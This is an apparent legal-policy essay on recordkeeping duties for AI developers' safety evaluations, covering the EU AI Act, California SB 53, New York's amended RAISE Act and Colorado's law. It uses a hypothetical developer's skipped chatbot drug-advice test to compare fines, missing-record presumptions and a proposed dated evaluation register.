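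Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and safeguards for ten years after a model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and their reasons for choosing particular methods. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable.

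The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can judge the results for itself. These samples help the Office check whether a test measured what the developer says it did, but they are unlikely to reveal rare failures. If a model failed 2% of the questions in a test, five random samples would have about a 10% chance of including a failure. To find such failures reliably, the Office would need to ask for the full results.

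The Code comes closer than any other AI rule to the standard for auditors' files, but unlike that standard, it does not freeze the file on a fixed date or explicitly require a developer to record disagreements among its staff. Following the Code also does not create a legal presumption that a developer has complied with the Act, as the European Union confirmed when it adopted the Omnibus.

### What the AI Office can do about a missing file

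The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose AI models until August 2, 2026. It can now require them to supply documents and information. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for a document, or supplying incorrect or incomplete information.

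A fine requires only that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently". The Commission does not have to show that anyone was hurt or that the missing file would have been damaging. It also does not have to prove what executives suspected, the point on which claims of willful blindness usually fail.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over chatbots and other systems whose makers also trained the underlying model. The Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff, recording the answers. The Office can also order the company to keep any data and documents needed to check compliance. Questioning staff is especially useful against a company that reports bad results only in person.

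These inspection powers concern the Act's rules on AI systems, which for an ordinary chatbot are mainly a few outright bans and duties to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act's separate procedure for models relies on requests for documents and on the Commission's own testing. Alder might therefore be searched more easily over an unlabelled chatbot than over a missing evaluation of the model behind it.

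The Commission has already issued a retention order to an AI company under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In January 2026, after X's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission told X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year.

No developer appears to have been fined under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in the first four months.

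### California's published promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A company that trained an equally capable model with less computing power could fall outside the law. A state agency must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

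A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks on its own, or escapes control. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved, which can be not at all.

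SB 53 does not require a developer to keep the tests behind those summaries. It only requires the developer to keep, for five years, any material it redacts from a published document, for instance to protect a trade secret. Suppose Alder writes a 40-page account of a test for bioweapons knowledge and redacts ten pages before publishing it. It must keep those ten pages. If it publishes a two-page summary instead, it has redacted nothing and the rule does not apply, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer the summary.

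Every three months, a large developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. It can propose another reasonable schedule. A developer that has made no such assessment has nothing to summarise. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

The law does more to get employees' safety concerns on record. It bars developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings, send the employee monthly updates, and share the warnings at least quarterly with directors and officers, except those accused of wrongdoing. An engineer who reports a concern can therefore create a record that her managers would have preferred not to have and that directors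 would find hard to deny seeing.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. That is small compared with the sums at stake in a large lawsuit. In the earlier example, a company that expected a hostile jury saved $75 million by not recording its test. But the cap does not limit what an injured person can recover under other laws, and courts may treat violating a safety statute as evidence of carelessness.

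In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) defend California's choice of transparency over liability. They think greater liability would mainly bring in insurers, who would struggle to price AI risks and might respond by putting lawyers in charge of investigations, as they did in cybersecurity. They argue that mandatory reports would give governments and insurers the data they lack.

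Their account of insurers fits the evidence from breach investigations. But SB 53 will produce good data only if developers' own records are good, and the law does little to ensure that they are. A collection of summaries would show which risks companies say they tested for, but researchers could not use it to compare two companies' results without knowing how each ran its tests.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

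Since January 2026, a second California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022, and it applies to developers and models of any size. The summary must address 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them.

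AB 2013 requires developers only to publish a summary of their datasets, and it sets no retention period. It also names no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair business practices. The law still gives developers some reason to keep records, since a company that kept no list of its datasets would struggle to write an accurate summary.

xAI sued to block the law at the end of December 2025. It argued that the summary would force it to give up trade secrets without compensation, that the state was compelling it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and that the requirements were too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. The trade-secret argument is hard to apply to a high-level summary, which a company can write without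 giving the proportions of its data mix.

### New York's lost replication rule

New York briefly had the strongest American rule on evaluation records. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025. It required large developers to record, "as and when reasonably possible", the specific tests they used to assess a frontier model and the results, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They had to keep the records while the model was in use and for five years afterward.

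That would have meant keeping the prompts, the scoring method and probably the model's settings. If Alder had used its model from 2027 to 2030, it would have had to keep these records until 2035. A reviewer with access to the model could have used them to rerun the test and compare the scores.

The replication duty was repealed. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that on March 27, 2026, Hochul signed an amendment she had negotiated with legislators. The amendment replaced the entire original text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. Going by the published dates, the original had taken effect about a week earlier, so the replication duty was law for only a few days. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

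The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments. It requires them to keep only redacted material, for five years. The amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also removed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

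New York remains stricter than California in a few ways. In its framework, a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires it to describe only its approach. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, compared with California's 15 days. But none of this replaces the lost rule, so a developer could comply fully with the amended Act without keeping records that would let an outsider repeat its tests.

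### Colorado and Washington

Colorado's legislators also cut back their law before it took effect. The original, passed in 2024, covered AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It would have required developers to tell deployers how they had evaluated a system for discrimination. Most deployers would have had to assess each system's impact every year and keep the assessments until three years after they stopped using the system.

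The state first delayed that law until June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one that drops the impact assessments and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, the types of data they trained it on and its known limitations. They will also have to keep records of their compliance for at least three years. The duty to disclose *known* limitations has the same weakness as the chemical-reporting rules that Wagner criticised, because a developer that has never checked its hiring software for bias has no known bias to disclose.

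The federal government had meanwhile come to oppose state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. When xAI sued Colorado over the original law in April 2026, the department joined the case on xAI's side. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law that overrides these ones. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agency buying an AI model could in principle agree to terms that displace part of California's rules.

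Instead of a federal statute, the United States has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with the president on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

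Awkwardly, the auditors will arrive a month before the standards. If the standards specify what a company must record about each evaluation, the auditors could report missing records, which none of the state laws requires anyone to check for. Otherwise, they will have to work from whatever files a company has chosen to keep. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure, but no statutory fine. If it had publicly claimed to comply, the Federal Trade Commission might accuse it of deceiving consumers.

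### Tests that nobody ran

Only the EU directly requires a developer to run evaluations of its models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the Act's text, which requires the developer of such a model to "perform model evaluation" using state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. If Alder never tested whether its most advanced model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would have broken the Act even though it had nothing to hide or delete. It would also have broken the Act if it ran the test but did not document it.

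California and New York penalize skipped tests indirectly, by requiring large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If Alder promises in its framework to run a bioweapons test before every major release and then skips one, the attorney general can seek a penalty. If Alder promises only to "consider appropriate evaluations", skipping the test may not be a breach. Alder can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

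The best-known allegation under SB 53 depends on the wording of the developer's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability. Its framework seemed to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such models, and the group said these were missing. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, which its tests suggested this one could not, but it acknowledged that the framework was ambiguous. California does not appear to have announced any penalty.

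The Midas Project could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both its framework and its assessment of the model. The group could not check the autonomy tests that OpenAI relied on in its answer. Other companies' lawyers could reasonably conclude that a detailed framework gives critics more material to use against a company. This is a drawback of letting developers write the promises that the state then enforces.

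Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose Alder ran five versions of its bioweapons test, failed four and published only the fifth result. Its summary would probably be misleading, and the four failed results would prove it, but neither state requires Alder to keep them. If Alder had run only the fifth version, the same summary would have been accurate. The law also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had tested very little might find it easier to show good faith than one with a worrying result in its files. The attorney general could reply, though, that reassuring the public on so little evidence was unreasonable.

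The duty to report incidents has a similar limit. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and neither state requires developers to search their logs for incidents they have missed. Anthropic's search of its stored transcripts in 2026 went further than either law would have required.

None of the American laws in the table covers Alder's drug test. Wrong advice about a cold remedy is not a catastrophic risk as California and New York define it, even if it harms thousands of people one at a time. Colorado's law concerns decisions about people's jobs, loans and similar opportunities. Harris would have a better argument in Europe, where the definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Alder could answer that much weaker chatbots give bad drug advice too.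 Alder could probably have skipped the test without breaking any of these laws, unless it sold the chatbot as a medical device, for which European law already requires clinical evidence.

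## Which recordkeeping duties would make documentation the safer choice

Alder can expect to save $2 million by never testing its chatbot's drug advice. Its expected liability without a test is $20 million, while testing the chatbot and fixing any hazard would cost an expected $22 million. Current American laws barely change that calculation, so a new duty would have to raise the cost of a missing record or lower the cost of an honest one.

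### Closing a $2 million gap

The simplest remedy is a fine for having no record of the test. If the fine were $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53, and regulators caught every offender, not testing would cost Alder $21 million, which is still less than the cost of testing. A $15 million fine would also be too small if Alder put the chance of detection at 10%, because it would add only $1.5 million to the expected cost. With that fine, testing would be cheaper only if Alder put the chance of detection above about 13%.

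A missing-record presumption has a much larger effect, because it changes who wins the lawsuit. Suppose the court presumes that the missing test would have exposed the hazard, and this raises the users' chance of winning from 20% to 60%. Alder's expected liability without a test becomes

20% × $500m × 60% = $60m.

| Rule and circumstances | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing |
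|---|---|---|
| No duty to keep a record | $20m | $22m |
| Certain fine of $1m | $21m | $22m |
| Fine of $15m, 10% chance of detection | $21.5m | $22m |
| Missing-record presumption | $60m | $22m |
| The same presumption, but only a third of the harm leads to claims | $20m | $22m |
| The same presumption, but the company can pay only $100m | $12m | $22m |

The presumption helps only people who sue. Many patients who fall ill after following the chatbot's advice may blame the drugs, and if two-thirds of the harm never leads to a claim, Alder is better off not testing. Alder is also better off not testing if paying $100 million would bankrupt it, since it could lose no more than that. A fine could still influence a company that poor, because a regulator can collect it before anyone is hurt. The fine would have to add more than $10 million to the expected cost of not testing.

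These figures assume that Alder can fix the hazard completely. If it can only halve the harm, and a jury would treat the test report as proof that Alder knew of the danger, then testing and keeping the report costs

$10m + 20% × ($60m + $125m) = $47m.

That is less than $60 million, but Alder may not expect a court to apply the presumption every time. If the chance that a court applies it is *d*, not testing costs $20 million + *d* × $40 million, so testing is cheaper only if *d* is above about 68%. With a complete fix, 5% would have been enough. A presumption is therefore a much more reliable incentive to test for hazards that a company can fix than for those it can't.

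### Ramakrishnan's penalties

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages, which could go to the victim or the state, for developers that fail to investigate their risks or hire independent experts to do so. In a stricter version, a developer that lost an injury suit would pay extra unless it had discovered the incident and disclosed it to the public or the government, even if it had made reasonable efforts to do so.

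After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of a developer without such experts would have to compensate the victims personally. They could also be liable if the developer had not taken a specific precaution that a comparable developer took, and that precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

In Alder's case, extra damages equal to the compensation would work well because they would raise the cost of not testing to $40 million. But the penalty applies only after a plaintiff wins, and a company benefits most from ignorance when plaintiffs rarely win. If the users had developed depression over many months and had only a 2% chance of winning, Alder's expected liability would be $2 million. The extra damages would have to be ten times the compensation to make the $22 million test worthwhile. A presumption would help these users more because it could improve their chance of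 winning.

Making directors personally liable partly solves the problem of bankruptcy, because a director who doesn't fear the company's bankruptcy may still fear his own. But no board could pay for a catastrophe, and companies commonly buy insurance for their directors, so a legislature would have to decide how much of this liability the insurance could cover.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these reforms would be enough. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of that damage, while an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% risk. The extra $40 million would reduce the expected damage by $1 billion, but the company can lose only its $5 billion, so under strict liability its own expected loss would fall by just $25 million. Negligence gives it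 a stronger reason to spend the money, since proof of care is a defence.

Liability can even encourage recklessness. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may rush out a risky but profitable model while it is being sued. The company has little to lose because it would go bankrupt anyway, and the model's success might save it. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection".

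He therefore wants the law to require investigation, with independent checks, before anyone is harmed. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature, but he now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. He does not specify what records developers would have to keep for the independent checks.

### Certificates, presumptions and reports

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers document their safety measures and every capability they discover, including abilities that appear unexpectedly during training. For each major release, the developer would write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Outside auditors would check the work, as they do for aircraft software, and an independent safety board could halt development.

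They argue that good documentation already protects a developer by showing that it took care, but their proposed cap on liability would do more to make it safe for a developer to record a failed test. The cap would cover developers that a federal body had certified. It is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry pays after an accident.

Suppose the cap is $100 million, and Alder finds the hazard, halves the harm and keeps a report that the jury treats as notice. Its expected liability falls from $125 million to $50 million, the same as if Alder had kept no report. But the cap also weakens the incentive to fix the chatbot. Releasing it unchanged would cost Alder an expected $80 million, compared with $110 million for fixing it first. The certifying body would therefore have to insist on the fix, and users would bear any losses above the cap.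 *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, similarly warns against giving developers "blanket immunity" in exchange for a certificate.

Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* would put the burden on developers from the start by having courts presume that an AI model behaves less predictably than a person, and that nobody should use one where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published analyses of how the model fails and independent tests on a representative sample of its real uses. Others would have to be able to verify the data and code behind the tests, though trusted reviewers could examine sensitive material in confidence. Each new use of the model would need a new review.

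Under these rules, Alder would need independent tests on the kinds of drug questions its users ask, and a court would ask whether it had removed any embarrassing examples. Croft's 20 questions would probably not be enough. The rules give developers a strong incentive to test, but the presumptions are too general to settle many cases. A judge could accept that chatbots are unpredictable without knowing whether Alder's carelessness had injured Harris. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish selected results from tests of how their models could go wrong, so Rane's claim that they reveal no such testing is also an overstatement.

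Schwarcz and Wolff would rely on reporting duties more than on wider liability. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), they argue that only rules that apply before harm occurs are likely to substantially change how companies test and audit their models. Their evidence comes from insurance against hacking. Insurers struggled to judge companies' security from questionnaires. Most set premiums by revenue and industry instead, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before.

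That experience weakens the case for requiring developers to carry insurance as a solution to bankruptcy. Suppose Alder has only $100 million but must insure against the full $500 million. If the insurer cannot tell whether Alder tested its chatbot, it will charge the same premium either way, and Alder will save the whole $22 million by not testing.

Trout (2026), who works for an AI insurance company, is more hopeful in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout points out that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, and thinks AI insurers could test models themselves. Developers could also insure each other through a jointly owned company. But Trout agrees that the law has to require more transparency first, because lawyers have restricted investigations of breaches.

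Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right that lawmakers should require reporting early. After California passed its data breach law in 2002, Congress took two decades to pass a broader duty to report cyber incidents. But a reporting duty needs a recordkeeping duty to support it.

### A register of evaluations

A single duty to keep a dated register could combine the best parts of these proposals. Before each planned evaluation, the developer would record what it planned to test, which version of the model it would test, and what result would count as a failure. It would then add the result or the reason for cancelling the test.

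A regulator would publish a list of hazards that every register had to cover. A developer could decide not to test for one, but would have to record and explain that decision.

| Element | What the developer would have to do | Main precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Dated register | Enter every evaluation it planned, ran, failed or cancelled, with reasons | Scientific pre-registration, auditors' files |
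| Versions | Keep the tested model, prompts and scoring method, and identify the datasets | New York's repealed replication rule |
| Release decisions | Record who approved the release, on what evidence, and who disagreed | Auditors' files |
| Retention | Keep everything while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, and change entries only by dated additions | New York's repealed rule, German medical files |
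| Confidential access | Show the full register to regulators and approved auditors | Inspections of brokers and auditors, the EU's AI Act |
| Presumption for gaps | Disprove what the missing record would have shown | *Mt. Clemens*, *Valcin*, German medical law |

Scientists pre-register a test by recording its design in advance, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusions. For full marks, they must also say whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) would have developers also fix the sampling method and release criteria before testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-Eval, a pre-registration protocol that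 researchers have drafted for AI evaluations.

The presumption would follow a recommendation in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report the European Commission requested from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. If a product lacked logs it should have had, or the victim could not get reasonable access to the logs, the court would presume whatever condition of liability the missing information would have proved. The producer could then try to disprove it.

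If the required drug test were missing from Alder's register, the court would presume that the test would have exposed the error. The chance that testing would have spared Harris would then rise from 48% to 60%, enough for him to win on that point. The presumption would also help the companion-chatbot user if the regulator's list included effects on mental health. The court would presume that the missing study would have shown that the chatbot can worsen depression, but she would still have to prove that it had worsened hers.

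Only a good explanation in the register would defeat the presumption. Otherwise Alder could write "too expensive" beside every hazard and be no worse off than it is now. The regulator could also fine a developer for missing entries before anyone was hurt, so the duty would affect companies that could never pay for the harm they caused.

The register would be especially useful when a manager cancels a test. Suppose Alder registers its 500-question test on February 20, the pilot produces alarming results on March 1, and a manager stops the work the next day. The register would contain the pilot's results and the reason for cancelling, so Harris would no longer have to piece together what the manager suspected. To make later edits detectable, Alder could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each entry on the day it was written. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text. It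 would no longer match the entry if anyone edited it, and it does not reveal the contents.

### Sanitised and excessive paperwork

Lawyers could teach staff to write entries that can't be used against the company. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who email their supervisors about possible design flaws, because the emails might later count against the company. Casper and his colleagues expect companies to stay this cautious about what staff write down unless the law requires documentation and outsiders examine it.

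A recordkeeping duty works best when it relies as little as possible on written accounts. Software can save a model's answers and scores automatically, and auditors can rerun a random sample of tests. If a developer had falsified 5% of its entries, an auditor who checked 30 entries at random would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one false entry. Auditors could also compare the register with server logs to find unregistered tests, such as 500 drug questions that engineers had put to a model.

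Short, standard entries would help keep the register from growing so long that nobody can find the failures. The auditor should judge whether an outsider could repeat the test from the file, regardless of the file's length.

Recordkeeping duties can't adequately capture what people only say or think, because they can't force people to be candid. A manager who cancels a test out of fear can write that the team had more urgent work, and an engineer can keep her doubts to herself. Interviews and whistleblower protections would reveal some of this.

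### Fewer tests

A developer may plan fewer tests if every failure goes on record. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) shows in a theoretical model that companies gather more information about their products if they can keep quiet about bad results. This also holds when companies are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect.

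Their model concerns disclosure to consumers, who may stop buying a product after bad news. A confidential register would hurt sales less, but plaintiffs could still obtain the entries in a lawsuit. That matters for Alder because testing and keeping the result would cost it $47 million if it could only halve the harm and expected a hostile jury, while not testing would cost $20 million with no presumption. A duty to record failures, with no penalty for skipping tests, could therefore strengthen the incentive not to test.

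For hazards on the regulator's list, the presumption is a good response because it raises the cost of not testing to as much as $60 million. A legislature could also bar punitive damages based on the register if the company had promptly corrected what it found, a condition borrowed from the fair-lending privilege. If this bar and the record of Alder's precautions led the jury to see the report as proof of care, testing would cost Alder $27 million. Testing would then be cheaper than not testing if Alder put the chance of facing the presumption above about 18%.

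The reply fails for unlisted hazards. Brook has no duty to test for the slow reinforcement of delusions if no regulator has thought of it. If Brook investigates anyway, it creates a record that plaintiffs can use, whereas a rival that does nothing has no gap in its register. Someone has to look for new hazards before regulators can list them. Ramakrishnan's independent investigators would be essential for this work because they have less to fear from what they find.

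### Dangerous and secret material

A register might describe how a model helped testers design a pathogen, or reveal a training method worth billions of dollars. Casper and his co-authors suggest giving the authorities developers' full documentation and the public a redacted version. For the most dangerous tests, auditors could read the details on the developer's computers, and the regulator could hold only the fingerprints. Judges can also limit who sees evidence in a lawsuit.

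The recordkeeping duty does not require a central archive of every developer's failed tests, which would be an attractive target for spies. Each developer already has to protect the model itself, which is usually more dangerous than a description of its failures. Some risk remains because each additional reader could leak something. For a few tests, the law might have to let the developer destroy the model's most hazardous answers after an auditor has verified the result.

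### Small and open-weight developers

If each entry takes two hours, a register with 500 entries a year takes 1,000 hours, or about half of one employee's working time. That would be a negligible burden for Google but a noticeable one for a company with five employees. Casper and his co-authors reply that documentation is generally less burdensome than rules about how to build a model, and that the largest developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments. Their reply is reasonable for large developers, but it does not resolve the problem for small ones.

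For small developers, a legislature could make the recordkeeping duty depend on how many people use the model and how much harm it could do. A start-up that adapts another company's model could rely on the original register and record only its own changes and tests.

Developers that publish their models' weights can keep the same pre-release register as other developers, and there is little reason to exempt them. But they cannot log what strangers do with a downloaded model. Presuming the worst from missing usage logs would punish them for not keeping records they could not make, while excusing them would preserve the advantage Ramakrishnan identified in having no logs. No recordkeeping rule can solve this problem, so a legislature would have to regulate the decision to publish or make the developer liable on a basis that does not depend on logs.

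### Innocent gaps

Files can go missing because a disk fails or an engineer leaves without handing over her notes. The judges who rewrote Rule 37(e) were right that a careless loss is weak evidence of what a file contained. The case for a presumption therefore rests on the fact that only the developer, and not Harris, could have kept a copy, rather than on the idea that missing results are usually bad.

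Several limits would make the rule fairer. The presumption could apply only if the developer was at fault and the gap made the plaintiff's case harder to prove, as in *Valcin*. The European expert group also wants regulators to weigh the cost of logging, the size of the risk and whether other evidence is available before requiring logs. A developer that had lost a test result but kept the model could rerun the test and use the new result to rebut the presumption.

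A release meeting is different because it can't be repeated. If Alder's managers had discussed the drug advice carefully and then lost the minutes, their memories might not persuade a jury, and Alder could have to pay damages even though it had not been careless. A legislature could reduce this unfairness by allowing the presumption to support compensation but never punitive damages. Removing the unfairness entirely would make Harris bear the consequences of the missing record again.
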